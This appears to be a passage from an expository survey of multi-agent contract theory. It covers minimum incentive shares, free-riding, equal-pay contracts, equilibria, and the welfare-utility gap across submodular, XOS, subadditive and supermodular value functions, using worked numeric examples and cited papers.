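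In the 2006 version, each agent has his own task, which is more likely to succeed if he works, and a fixed rule determines from the task results whether the project succeeds. The reviewer example fits this version, with the rule that the project succeeds if at least one task does.

Suppose the principal wants the team S to work and offers member i a share α. If he works along with the others, he expects α·f(S) − cᵢ. If he alone shirks, he expects α·f(S∖{i}). He therefore works if α times his marginal contribution covers his cost, and the smallest share that achieves this is

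ρᵢ = cᵢ / f(i | S∖{i}).

By convention, an agent who is indifferent works. Agents outside S get no share, so they shirk. Adding up the members' shares gives ρ(S), and the principal keeps

g(S) = (1 − ρ(S))·f(S).

The principal chooses the team S with the largest g(S). A team is feasible if ρ(S) is at most 1. When value depends only on team size and everyone has the same cost c, each member of a team of k needs the share c/m(k), so ρ(k) = ck/m(k).

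An agent who adds little needs a larger share than an equally costly colleague who adds a lot, which Aharoni and colleagues note may seem counterintuitive. In the interpreter example without the new client, Tom adds 1 to Ruth and Ruth adds 2 to Tom, so if both have the same cost, Tom's share must be twice Ruth's. An agent with a positive cost who adds nothing will not work for any share. The forklift team with values (2, 2, 3) can never have exactly two people working, because the second adds nothing.

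The principal gains nothing by also paying agents when the project fails. Shirking makes failure more likely, so this payment would weaken the incentive the share creates. Fines for failure would strengthen it, but the model assumes agents never pay the principal. Dütting and colleagues prove that under these assumptions no contract does better than shares. If the project has more than two possible outcomes, another contract may be better, but shares still give the best guarantee to a principal who knows only the expected value of each team.

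### Three answers to how many reviewers to hire

Suppose the publisher earns 100 if the error is removed, each working reviewer independently spots it with probability ½, and reading the draft costs a reviewer 4. With k reviewers working, the publisher's expected earnings are f(k) = 100(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

| Reviewers k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value f(k) | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.75 | 96.88 |
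| Last reviewer's contribution m(k) | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.13 |
| Welfare f(k) − 4k | 46 | 67 | 75.5 | 77.75 | 76.88 |
| Total share ρ(k) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.56 | 6.40 |
| Principal's utility g(k) | 46 | 51 | 3.5 | −146.25 | −523.13 |

If the publisher could verify the work, she would hire four reviewers at 4 each and keep 77.75. With hidden effort, she would have to promise each of the four 64 per cent of the value, and would owe 240 on average for a project worth 93.75.

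The feasible team with the highest welfare has three reviewers. A public body that cares more about welfare than its own surplus might choose it, although the reviewers' shares take up 96 per cent of the value. The principal keeps the most with two reviewers. She promises each of them 16 per cent of the value, so she expects to pay 24 in total for effort that costs them 8 together. She keeps an expected 51.

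### Free-riding

The publisher cannot get all four reviewers to read the draft, even if she splits her whole income equally among them. If the other three read it, the fourth raises its expected value by 6.25 by reading it too, but he receives only a quarter of that, about 1.56. Reading costs him 4, so he is better off signing the draft unread. With three reviewers, an equal split works, because each raises the expected value by 12.5 and receives a third of that, about 4.17, which is more than his cost.

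At the minimum share, an agent's expected pay minus his cost is exactly what he would get by shirking:

ρᵢ·f(S) − cᵢ = ρᵢ·f(S∖{i}).

The principal must leave each agent his share of what the others would produce without him. In the team of two, this is 16 per cent of 50, or 8 each. In the team of three, it is 32 per cent of 75, or 24 each. The three agents together take 72 of the 75.5 in welfare, leaving 3.5 for the principal.

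Hiring a third reviewer also makes the first two more expensive. Each now adds 12.5 to the project's value, given the others' work, instead of 25, so their shares double. The principal's expected payments rise from 24 to 84, while the project's value rises by 12.5. If she could verify the work, the third reviewer would cost her only 4.

Complements leave less room for free-riding, because the others produce little without the agent who shirks. In the clinic, the surgeon and the anaesthetist are worth 10 together, while the surgeon is worth 1 alone and the anaesthetist 0. Suppose effort costs each of them 2. The surgeon needs a 2/10 share of the value and would get nothing by shirking, because the anaesthetist cannot treat anyone alone. The anaesthetist adds 9, so needs a 2/9 share, and would still get 0.22 by shirking. The clinic keeps 5.78, compared with 6 if it could verify the work.

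### How large a team can be

A buyer who can verify work at least breaks even on a team of k as long as f(k) ≥ ck. With hidden effort, the total share ck/m(k) must be at most 1, so ck ≤ m(k). If f is symmetric and XOS, the last agent adds at most the average, f(k)/k, and therefore

f(k) ≥ ck².

If a project is worth at most 100 and each agent's effort costs 4, the principal can hire at most 25 agents when their work can be verified and at most 5 when effort is hidden. To hire twice as many agents when effort is hidden, the principal needs a project worth at least four times as much.

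The limit is tight for additive functions. Suppose each courier delivers parcels worth 20 at a cost of 4, and the principal sees only the total. Each courier needs a fifth of the total to be willing to work, so five couriers would leave her nothing. If she could see what each courier delivered, she would gain 16 from each one, however many she hired. Hidden effort therefore limits team size even when agents do not affect each other's work.

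The limit can fail for functions that are only subadditive. In the shop with the safety-course prize, each employee adds 1 to the full team's value. With 100 employees who each have a cost of 0.01, the shares add up to 1, so the team is feasible even though it is worth only 2 and ck² is 100.

Dütting and colleagues prove a version for agents with different costs and contributions. If f is XOS, then over the principal's best team, and over every group S inside it,

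Σ_{i∈S} √cᵢ ≤ √f(S).

Their proof needs only the team's feasibility. Write mᵢ for member i's contribution to the team.

1. The shares cᵢ/mᵢ of the members of S add up to at most 1, because the whole team is feasible.
2. The contributions mᵢ of the members of S add up to at most f(S), by the sum-of-marginals bound for XOS functions.
3. Each √cᵢ is the product of √(cᵢ/mᵢ) and √mᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these products is at most the square root of the first sum times the square root of the second, which is at most √f(S).

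When k agents have equal cost c, the inequality becomes k√c ≤ √f(k), which is the limit from the symmetric case. For a project worth 100, the square roots of the agents' costs can add up to at most 10. One agent with a cost of 64 and two with a cost of 1 each reach this limit, since 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. This team is feasible if the three contribute 80, 10 and 10, because their shares are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The limit also allows a team of ten agents with a cost of 1 each.

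### The principal's utility loses the structure of f

The principal's utility g can be negative and non-monotone even when the value function f is monotone and submodular. Dütting and colleagues give an example with two agents who each have a cost of 0.25. Either agent alone is worth 0.5, and both together are worth 0.75. An agent working alone needs a share of ½, which leaves the principal 0.25. If both work, each adds only 0.25 and needs the entire value as his share, so g is (1 − 2) × 0.75 = −0.75.

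The principal's utility also need not be submodular. Suppose the first person on a telephone helpline is worth 90 because he keeps the line open, and each further person adds 10. Each person adds no more than the one before, so f is submodular. If each person has a cost of 0.6, the principal keeps 89.4 with one person, 88 with two, 90.2 with three, 91.2 with four and 91 with five. The second person lowers her utility because the first is no longer indispensable, which raises his share from less than 1 per cent to 6 per cent. The third and fourth leave everyone else's share unchanged, and she gains from adding them. Stopping at the first loss is safe when work is verified and f is submodular, but here it would leave her with one person instead of four.

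If f is only XOS, g may not even be subadditive. Suppose each member of the forklift team has a cost of 0.3. Getting all three to work requires a share of 0.3 for each, which leaves the principal a payoff of 0.3. Now split the team into one worker and a pair. The single worker gives 1.7, but no contract can make the pair work, so by convention its g is minus infinity and the sum is below 0.3.

### Other equilibria

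The minimum shares make it worthwhile for each member to work if all the others do. Full effort is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing only his own behaviour. The same contract may have other equilibria, in which fewer agents work.

Every contract has at least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Among sets of agents with positive shares αᵢ, let S be one that maximises f(S) − Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ/αᵢ. If agent i starts or stops working, his payoff changes by αᵢ times the change in this quantity. Nobody can gain by switching, so S is an equilibrium.

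When f is submodular, full effort is the only equilibrium apart from ties. If only some of the team is working, an agent who is shirking would add at least as much to this smaller group as to the full team, so his share covers his cost and he joins. Hatakeyama (2025) gives a short proof in *Incentives and discrimination*, in which adding any small amount to the minimum shares removes the ties. In the team of two reviewers, a reviewer with a share of 0.16 gains 4 by working if his colleague works and 8 if his colleague shirks. With a share slightly above 0.16, he prefers to work in either case.

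The forklift team is different because it also has an equilibrium in which only one worker works, with a value of 2 instead of 3. Each of the three workers has a share of 0.3 and a cost of 0.3. A lone worker receives 0.6, so he keeps working, while a second would add nothing and so does not join him. Larger shares do not remove this equilibrium, because a second worker adds nothing whatever his share is. Any share large enough to keep a worker in the full team, where he adds 1, is also large enough to keep him working alone, where he adds 2.

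The forklift function is XOS, so being XOS does not rule out bad equilibria. In the ten-agent XOS example, the first agent adds 112 and the later ones add 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 20. The minimum share is c/20. If one agent works alone, a second would add 4 and recover only a fifth of his cost. One agent working alone is therefore an equilibrium, in which the principal gets a project worth 112 instead of 220.

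In the clinic, neither person works if each expects the other to stay at home. To prevent this, the principal would have to pay the surgeon enough to work alone. Working alone, he adds 1 at a cost of 2, so he would need twice the value of the project.

Most work on computing contracts assumes that the agents settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers. For supermodular functions, *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) describes how to find this equilibrium by starting with every agent working and repeatedly removing agents who would do better by not working. Each departure lowers what any other agent's work would add, so no agent who has left wants to return, and the process ends at the largest equilibrium.

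The principal can sometimes do better if agents randomise between working and shirking, even when f is submodular. According to Dütting and colleagues, she gains at most a constant factor this way when f is submodular or XOS. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) proves that she gains nothing when f is supermodular, even if a mediator draws a team at random and recommends to each agent whether to work.

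### Unequal pay for identical agents

A principal may not want to rely on the agents choosing the good equilibrium. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003, published in the American Economic Review in 2004) studies what she must pay to make full effort the only equilibrium. She may have to pay identical agents different amounts for doing the same thing.

In Winter's main model, each agent has a task, and the project succeeds only if every task is completed. An agent who works always completes his task. Suppose there are three agents, each with an effort cost of 1, and an agent who shirks still completes his task with probability ½. If nobody else works, one agent's effort raises the probability of success from ⅛ to ¼. If one other agent works, it rises from ¼ to ½, and if both others work, from ½ to 1.

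A bonus of 2 for success is enough for an agent who expects both colleagues to work. But if everyone has this bonus, nobody working is also an equilibrium, because an agent who works alone raises his expected bonus by only 0.25. To rule out this equilibrium, the principal offers one agent a bonus of 8, so that he works whatever the others do. The second agent knows this and works for 4, and the third, who can count on both, works for 2. The bonuses total 14 instead of 6, and no cheaper set of publicly known bonuses guarantees full effort.

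In the general symmetric model, equal pay is optimal exactly when the last agent adds no more than any other, meaning m(n) ≤ m(k) for every k. Submodular functions satisfy this condition. The ten-agent XOS function violates it, because the second agent adds 4 and the last adds 20. Winter also proves that the principal must pay every agent a different amount exactly when each agent adds more than the one before.

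Nearly identical agents can receive very different pay, and agents who differ can receive equal pay. In slides for a 2024 course, Winter gives three agents with costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, whose best bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2, so the agent with the lowest cost gets the highest bonus. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) gives an example of equal pay. Two agents each have a cost of 1, but if they shirk, one completes their task with probability ½ and the other with probability ⅔. The minimum bonuses are 2 and 3, but the cheapest way to make full effort the only equilibrium is to pay both agents 3.

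For supermodular functions, Hatakeyama shows that the cheapest such contract ranks the agents and gives each a share equal to his cost divided by what he adds to those ranked before him. These contributions add up to the value of the whole team, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the shares of k agents with cost c add up to at least ck²/f(k). The limit f(k) ≥ ck² therefore also applies to complementary agents when the principal requires full effort to be the only equilibrium. Meeting the limit is not always enough. The clinic meets it, since 2 × 2² = 8 is less than 10, but neither person adds enough alone to be ranked first.

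Hatakeyama applies the same inequality to a firm that can also choose how to organise the work. The firm pays least when each agent, in ranked order, adds the same amount to the chance of success, and everyone then gets the same bonus. For example, two consultants have to prepare an analysis and a written report, and the project's chance of success equals the completed fraction of the less complete task. If each takes one task and only one of them works, the chance of success is zero. If each takes half of both tasks and only one works, the chance is 50 per cent, so their contributions add up and neither has to rely on the other.

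Winter's result also depends on the agents knowing each other's contracts. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, consider private offers. With two agents in Winter's model, the same cost of 1 and the same probability of ½, public bonuses must be 4 and 2, or 6 in total. If instead the first agent gets 4 or 2 with equal probability and the second does not know which, the second expects his effort to add ⅜ to the probability of success, the average of ¼ and ½. A bonus of 2⅔ is then enough for him, and the average total is 5⅔. The best scheme makes each agent think it equally likely that he ranks first or second, and in the limit pays both 2⅔, or 5⅓ in total. Secrecy therefore makes equal pay optimal and saves the firm money, but only if agents cannot prove to each other what they earn.

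Unequal pay is also unnecessary if agents can coordinate. In the example with three agents and bonuses of 2, each agent nets 1 if all work and 0.25 if all shirk, so they prefer the equilibrium in which all work. Winter shows that the equal minimum bonuses are optimal if groups of agents can change their behaviour together and each additional working agent contributes more than the last.

### The price of equal pay

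When agents differ, their minimum shares are unequal, and a firm may have reasons to equalize them. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) mentions Suma Wholefoods, a British food cooperative that pays everyone the same, and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, where the highest pay is 3 to 9 times the lowest. Under equal pay, every team member must get the largest minimum share of any member, so one agent who is hard to motivate raises the cost of the whole team.

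For submodular functions, Ding and colleagues prove that the principal can keep at least about 1/log₂ n of the utility she would have with unrestricted shares. Suppose the members of her best unrestricted team are sorted by share, largest first, and split into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The group of eight starts at the eighth place, so the seven members before it have shares at least as large as its first member's. Paying all eight what that first member gets thus costs no more than the original shares. By submodularity, this pay is still enough to motivate each member when only the group works, because each member adds at least as much to a smaller team. The groups' values add up to at least the team's value. With 1,000 agents there are ten groups, so the best of them leaves the principal at least a tenth of her unrestricted utility.

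*Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) finds that the worst-case loss is of order log n / log log n for every class from additive to XOS, and at least of order √n for subadditive functions.

Allowing some inequality makes the loss much smaller. If the largest share may be up to √n times the smallest, the principal keeps at least a third of her unrestricted utility, however many agents there are. For two agents, Ding and colleagues determine the worst case exactly. If one share may be up to β times the other, the principal's unrestricted utility is at most 1 + 1/√(β+1) times her utility under this limit. This factor is 1.71 for equal pay, 1.5 for a ratio of 3 and 1.32 for a ratio of 9.

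Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025), in *Fair Team Contracts*, propose a weaker requirement than equal pay. They call a contract fair if no member would gain by swapping shares with another, taking into account that the swap may change who works and who shirks. The paper assumes that f is submodular, which ensures a unique equilibrium after any swap.

In their main example, working costs each of two agents 0.05, and they add 0.5 and 0.25 to the project's value, whatever the other does. The smallest shares that make them work are 0.1 and 0.2, which leave the principal 0.525. The first agent nets 0.025. If the two swapped shares, the second would stop working and the first would get 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the first envies the second. Raising the first agent's share to 2/15 removes the envy, because he then nets 0.05 without swapping. The principal keeps 0.5, compared with 0.45 under equal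 pay.

Chen and colleagues prove that the cheapest fair contract for any team sets a common minimum share and pays each agent either that or the share he needs to work, whichever is larger. The common minimum is the largest value of ρᵢ·f(S∖{i})/f(S) over members i of the team. It is high when some member needs a large share but the others produce most of the value without him, since a colleague who took over his share would then lose little by not working. Leaving out at most one member, no one's share is more than twice anyone else's. The best fair contract gives the principal at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract, and some cases with two agents and an additive value function reach this factor.

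## How much of the best welfare can the principal keep?

A contract that pays shares gets a team to work and divides the resulting welfare between the principal and the agents. In the reviewer example, the feasible team with the highest welfare has three reviewers and creates 75.5. The publisher does best with two reviewers and keeps 51, about two thirds of the best welfare. The fraction can be much smaller with other projects and costs.

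Aharoni and colleagues measure this with the **welfare-utility gap**. For a single instance, they divide the highest welfare of any feasible team by the highest utility the principal can get. For the publisher, this ratio is about 1.5. The gap of a class is the largest value the ratio takes or approaches across its instances. If a class has a gap of 5, a principal who maximizes her own utility can always get at least a fifth of the welfare that the best feasible team creates.

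The gap does not count the welfare lost when hidden effort makes teams infeasible. Suppose ten couriers each deliver parcels worth 10 at a cost of 9. If the principal could verify the work, all ten would work, creating a welfare of 10. With hidden effort, each courier needs 90 per cent of the total, so she can hire only one, who creates a welfare of 1. She keeps all of it, so the gap is 1. For subadditive functions, this loss is at most a factor of n, because a team's welfare is at most the sum of what its members would create alone, and so some member alone creates at least 1/n of it. The principal keeps all the welfare that agent creates, because an agent who works alone at the minimum share nets nothing.

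The table gives the bounds of Aharoni and colleagues. The lower bounds come from examples and the upper bounds from proofs that cover the whole class. The o(1) term goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

| Class of f | Agents | Gap is at least | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | identical | 4 − 4/n | 5 |
| Submodular | any | 4 − 4/n | 5 |
| XOS | identical | 4 − 4/n | 16 + o(1) |
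| XOS | any | 4 − 4/n | 188 |
| Subadditive | identical | order √n | n |
| Supermodular | identical | no finite bound | no finite bound |

The lower bound for additive functions carries over to the submodular and XOS rows because those classes contain the additive functions. Until this work, the best known upper bound was 2n, from *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024), so nobody knew whether the gap had to grow with the number of agents. Aharoni and colleagues call the constant bounds surprising, because in auctions the seller's revenue can be a far smaller part of the welfare. But the principal in this model knows f and every agent's cost, and only the effort is hidden from her, whereas a seller does not know what the bidders would pay.

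### Hiring half the team

Suppose 20 couriers each deliver parcels worth 20 at a cost of 1, and the principal sees only the total. Each courier needs a share of 1/20 to be willing to work. Hiring all 20 gives the best welfare, 400 − 20 = 380, but their shares add up to 1, so the principal keeps nothing. If she hires k couriers, she keeps (1 − k/20) · 20k = k(20 − k). This is largest at k = 10, where she keeps 100, so the best welfare is 3.8 times the most she can keep.

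The general example has f(k) = kn and c = 1. The full team's welfare is n² − n, and the principal's utility from hiring k agents is k(n − k), which is at most n²/4. If n is even, she reaches this maximum by hiring half the agents, and the ratio of the best welfare to her utility is 4 − 4/n. The factor of 4 arises because she hires half the agents and pays them half the value they create. With 20 couriers, she hires ten and pays them 100 in total for effort that costs them 10.

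No symmetric submodular function does worse than this if the best feasible team for welfare has an even number of members. Half of that team produces at least half of its value, f(n). Each member adds at least as much to the half as to the full team, so the half's total share is at most half the full team's, and therefore at most ½. The principal keeps at least half of half the value, or f(n)/4, and f(n) is more than the welfare.

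### Splitting a submodular team into three

When agents differ, half the team may be worthless, or one member may need most of the total share. Aharoni and colleagues therefore split the best feasible team S into parts and show that the principal can do well with at least one of them.

The proof uses submodularity. When some members leave a team, each remaining member adds at least as much as before and so needs no larger a share. Suppose the members of a subset T of S have shares in S that add up to at most ½. If only T works, its members' shares still add up to at most ½, so the principal keeps at least half of f(T), and hence at least half of T's welfare.

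Suppose first that no member of S needs a share above ½. Add members one at a time to a group A as long as their shares total at most ½. The next member alone forms B, and the rest form C. For example, if the shares are 30, 10, 5, 20, 15 and 20 per cent, A gets the first three members, B the fourth and C the last two. The shares in A and B total more than ½ and those of the whole team total at most 1, so the shares in C total less than ½. The welfare of S is at most the sum of the welfare of A, B and C. The principal's best utility is at least half the welfare of A, at least half that of C and, because B is a single agent, at least the full welfare of B. The welfare of S is therefore at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 times her best utility.

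If one member needs more than ½, the others together need less than ½. The same reasoning with two parts gives 1 + 2 = 3.

The gap for submodular functions thus lies between 4 and 5. Because it is at most 5, an algorithm that approximates the principal's best utility also approximates the best feasible welfare. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a team whose utility for the principal is within a factor of 3.287 of the best, so the same team has at least about a sixteenth of the best feasible welfare.

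### Symmetric XOS functions

Under an XOS function, half a team can cost more to motivate than the whole team. In the forklift team, for example, shares can motivate three workers but not two. A principal who wants a smaller team has to look for a size at which the last member adds enough value for shares to motivate the team.

Aharoni and colleagues give a procedure for finding one. Let n be the size of the feasible team with the highest welfare, and assume that 4 divides n.

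1. Start with n/4 agents. By the chord property, they are worth at least f(n)/4.
2. Remove agents one at a time for as long as the last one adds at most half of m(n), the contribution of the n-th agent to the full team.
3. The removed agents together contributed at most (n/4)·m(n)/2. For an XOS function, n·m(n) is at most f(n), so this is at most f(n)/8. At least f(n)/8 is left, which also shows that the procedure stops before it runs out of agents.
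4. The k agents who remain are at most a quarter of the full team, and the last of them adds more than half of m(n). Their total share ck/m(k) is therefore less than half of cn/m(n). The full team is feasible, so cn/m(n) is at most 1, and the principal pays out less than half.

The principal keeps at least f(n)/16. Rounding n/4 to a whole number adds the o(1) term. The argument also works if the agents' costs differ, because the quarter of the agents with the lowest costs bear at most a quarter of the total cost.

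The procedure may end with a single agent. With n = 100 agents, a cost of 2 each and f(k) = k² + k + n² + n, the first agent adds 10,102 and the k-th adds 2k for k ≥ 2. Every team of two or more therefore needs a total share of 1 and leaves the principal nothing. The procedure starts with 25 agents and removes all but one, which leaves the principal 10,100. The full team's welfare is 20,200 − 200 = 20,000, about twice what the principal keeps, while the guarantee allows a ratio of up to 16.

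A different stopping rule halves the constant. It starts with n/2 agents, who are worth at least f(n)/2, and removes them one at a time while the total share exceeds ½. If the share exceeds ½ with k agents, the k-th adds less than 2ck, so the removed contributions total at most c·(n/2)(n/2 + 1), or about cn²/4. A feasible XOS team satisfies cn² ≤ f(n), so the loss is at most about f(n)/4. The remaining team is worth at least about f(n)/4, and the principal keeps at least half of that. The gap for symmetric XOS functions is therefore at most 8 + o(1).

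### XOS functions when the agents differ

Aharoni and colleagues obtain the constant 188 from an algorithm that finds a good team. The constant combines the losses from each step of the algorithm, and they expect later work to lower it. The main obstacle is that an agent can add a lot to the full team but little or nothing to a part of it, so splitting the team into cheap parts does not work directly.

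Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Feasible Contracts*, independently proved that the best welfare and the best utility are within a constant factor of each other for XOS functions. One of their lemmas removes the obstacle. Let S be a feasible team and T a part of it. Starting from T, they repeatedly remove any agent who adds less than half as much to the current group as to S, until no such agent is left. Each removal lowers the group's value by less than half of what that agent adds to S. By the sum-of-marginals bound, the removed agents' contributions to S add up to at most f(T), so the remaining group U is worth at least half of f(T). Everyone in U adds at least half as much to U as to S, so nobody's share more than doubles.

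For example, two members of the forklift team each add 1 to the full team, but neither adds anything to the other alone, so the rule removes one of them. The one who remains adds 2 on his own, the full value of the pair.

The lemma combines with the splitting argument for submodular functions to give a much smaller constant than 188.

1. Fill a group with members of S until the next one would bring the group's total share above ¼, and set that next member aside as a single agent. Do this three times. Each group together with its single agent needs more than ¼, so less than ¼ is left over, and the remaining members form a fourth group.
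2. Apply the lemma to each of the four groups. The part that remains has at least half of the group's value and needs a total share of at most ½, so it leaves the principal at least a quarter of the group's value.
3. The welfare of each group is therefore at most 4 times her best utility, and that of each single agent at most 1 times. In total, the welfare of S is at most 4·4 + 3 = 19 times her best utility.

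The gap for XOS functions is thus at most 19, and the couriers show that it cannot be below 4.

### One indispensable last agent

For subadditive functions, no constant works. The example of Aharoni and colleagues has f(k) = √n + k·(n − 2√n)/(n − 1) for teams smaller than n, f(n) = n, and a cost of 1/√n per agent. With 100 agents this means

f(k) = 10 + 80k/99 for k from 1 to 99, f(100) = 100, and c = 0.1.

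The first agent adds 10.8, the next 98 add about 0.81 each, and the last adds 10.

| Team size k | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value f(k) | 10.8 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 90 | 100 |
| Total share ρ(k) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 12.25 | 1 |
| Welfare f(k) − ck | 10.7 | 11.4 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 80.1 | 90 |
| Principal's utility g(k) | 10.7 | 8.7 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1,012.6 | 0 |

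Only teams of one to eight agents and the full team are feasible. The full team has a welfare of 90 but leaves the principal nothing, so she hires one agent and keeps 10.7. The ratio of the best welfare to what she keeps is 8.4. Aharoni and colleagues state a lower bound of √n − 1, which would be 9 here. This is slightly too high because their proof takes f(1) to be √n, while their formula gives slightly more. The error does not affect the order of growth. With 10,000 agents, the ratio is about 98.

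This happens because each member adds 10 to the full team, although the average value per member is only 1. If anyone shirks, the team's value falls from 100 to 90, so a small share is enough to motivate each member. In an XOS team of 100 worth 100, the last agent could add at most 1, so each member would need a share at least ten times as large. The subadditive function makes one very large team affordable but no medium-sized one, so the principal has no smaller team to fall back on.

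The ratio also depends on a cost at which paying the full team takes almost exactly all of the value it produces. If each agent's cost were 0.05 instead of 0.1, paying the full team would take only half of that value. The principal would keep 50 out of a welfare of 95, and the ratio would fall to 1.9.

For identical agents, the gap grows no faster than √n. Let n be the size of the best feasible team for welfare. Feasibility and subadditivity give cn ≤ m(n) ≤ f(1). If f(n) is at most √n·f(1), a single agent already leaves the principal about f(n)/√n or more. If f(n) is larger, we can start with √n/2 agents, who are worth at least about f(n)/(2√n), and remove agents until the total share is at most ½. As in the XOS argument, the removed agents contribute at most about cn/4 in total, and cn/4 ≤ f(1)/4 < f(n)/(4√n). The remaining agents are therefore worth at least about f(n)/(4√n), and the principal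 keeps at least half of that. So the gap is at most about 8√n for large n.

### Why closeness to a concave function does not help

Every symmetric subadditive function is within a factor of 2 of a concave one, and symmetric concave functions have a gap of about 4, but these two facts do not imply a gap of at most about 8 for symmetric subadditive functions. The example with 100 agents shows why, even though its value function is much closer to a concave function than a factor of 2.

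The least concave function above f is a straight line from 10.8 for one agent to 100 for all 100, and it is never more than about 10 per cent above f. But under this function the last agent adds only 0.9 instead of 10, so the full team would need a total share of about 11. The largest feasible team has nine agents and a welfare of 17.1, while the principal can still keep 10.7 by using one agent. The ratio of the best welfare to what the principal keeps therefore falls from 8.4 to 1.6.

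Smoothing the function hardly changes any team's value, but it makes the best team infeasible, so the highest feasible welfare drops from 90 to 17.

### Complementary agents

With supermodular functions, the principal may be unable to keep anything. Suppose f(k) = k(k + 1)/2 and each agent has a cost of 1. The k-th agent adds k, so each member of a team of k needs a share of 1/k, and the shares always add up to 1. The principal's utility is therefore always 0, although ten agents create a welfare of 55 − 10 = 45. The ratio of the best welfare to the principal's utility is infinite even with two agents, whose welfare is 3 − 2 = 1.

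Aharoni and colleagues use a similar sequence in their proof, but with their sequence the last agent adds slightly more than they state, so the principal's utility is positive. The sequence k(k + 1)/2 avoids this problem.

The principal gains nothing by hiring fewer people here. Halving this complementary team also halves what each remaining member adds, so everyone's share doubles and the total share stays the same. In a team of couriers, each courier's contribution would not change, so halving the team would halve the total share. If each agent's cost is 0.99 instead of 1, every team needs a total share of 0.99. With ten agents, welfare is 45.1 and the principal keeps 0.55, a ratio of 82.

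### Value and welfare

A start-up or a public institution may want the largest possible output from a feasible team, whatever the effort costs the agents. Maximising value can be very different from maximising welfare. For example, a single agent with a value of 1 and a cost of 1 is feasible with a share of 1, but the welfare is 0.

For identical agents and an XOS function, the difference shrinks as the team grows. A feasible team of k satisfies ck² ≤ f(k). Dividing by k shows that its total cost ck is at most f(k)/k, so

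w(k) ≥ (1 − 1/k)·f(k).

The cost of effort is therefore at most a tenth of the value in a feasible team of ten, and at most a fiftieth in a team of 50. The 20 couriers reach this limit, with a cost of 20 and a value of 400. If the feasible team with the highest value has k members, its welfare is at least 1 − 1/k times the highest feasible welfare.

Both assumptions matter. The shop's value function is only subadditive, and its feasible team of 100 employees is worth 2 at a total cost of 1, so welfare is half the value instead of at least 99 per cent of it. When agents differ, one of them can bear most of the cost. For example, the XOS team of three with costs of 64, 1 and 1 and a value of 100 is feasible, but its welfare is 34.

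For any class of functions, welfare and value stay close if the agents' total share is well below 1. When ρ(S) is at most b,

(1 − b)·f(S) ≤ g(S) ≤ w(S) ≤ f(S),

so with b = ½ the principal's utility, the welfare and the value are within a factor of 2 of each other. Feldman and colleagues use this in their work on budgets. They call an agent light if he needs at most half of the value when he works alone, and heavy if he needs more. In a feasible team under a subadditive function, at most one agent is heavy, because each agent adds no more to the team than he is worth alone. If f is XOS, a feasible team of light agents always contains a team with a constant fraction of its value and a total share bounded away from 1. Maximising value, welfare or utility among light agents therefore gives the same result up to a constant factor. Only a single heavy agent, like the one whose cost equals his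 value, can pull value far away from the other two.

### What a cap on the shares costs

A principal may also want to limit the total share, for instance if investors insist on keeping part of the project. Feldman and colleagues ask how much is lost when the limit falls from B to b, assuming that every agent is still affordable on his own. For submodular functions, they find that the worst-case loss in both value and welfare is exactly a factor of ⌈2B/b⌉ − 1 or n, whichever is smaller.

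Lowering the limit from 1 to ½ can therefore reduce the best welfare by a factor of 3 when three additive agents each need a third of the value, because the new limit allows only one of them to be paid enough. Lowering it from 1 to 0.99 can reduce the best welfare by a factor of 2 when two agents each need half. For XOS functions, the reduction factor is still at most proportional to B/b.

For subadditive functions, even the smallest reduction in the limit can lower the highest feasible welfare by a factor of order √n. In the example with 100 agents, a limit of 0.99 rules out the full team, and the highest feasible welfare falls from 90 to 15.7, the welfare of a team of eight.

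A limit above 1 means the project is subsidised. Aharoni and colleagues show that for XOS functions, the principal's best utility without a subsidy is still a constant fraction of the best welfare under any limit clearly below 2. If the limit may grow with the number of agents, no constant fraction is guaranteed even for additive functions, as in the example of ten couriers with a cost of 9 each.

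### If the agents randomise or coordinate badly

For XOS functions, the principal gains at most a constant factor when agents randomise. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* proves that this holds even for coarse correlated equilibria, the most permissive of the standard randomised equilibria. In these, a mediator draws the working team at random, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator's recommendation. For subadditive functions, the gain can be of order √n, and *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* shows that it is never of larger order.

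The principal can lose far more if the agents settle on a bad equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives an XOS example in which every contract has an equilibrium that leaves the principal only a fraction of order 1/n² of the best welfare. For submodular functions, however, she can modify any contract so that every equilibrium, including every coarse correlated one, leaves her at least a constant fraction of what she had in the original equilibrium.

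## How can a good team be found, and how many questions about the value function does it take?

A small welfare-utility gap guarantees that a good team exists, but the principal still has to find it. With a symmetric value function, she can do this by using n value queries to learn f(1), …, f(n) and sorting the agents by cost. As with a demand query, she needs to consider only the k cheapest agents for each size k. Among teams of size k, they create the most welfare and also leave her the most, because a team's total share is its total cost divided by m(k). This works whatever class f belongs to.

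Suppose the publisher's three reviewers have costs of 2, 4 and 10. Hiring only the cheapest leaves her 48. Hiring the two cheapest requires a total share of 6/25 and leaves her 57. Hiring all three would require a total share of 16/12.5, which is more than the whole value, so she hires the two cheapest.

### Submodular functions and very large n

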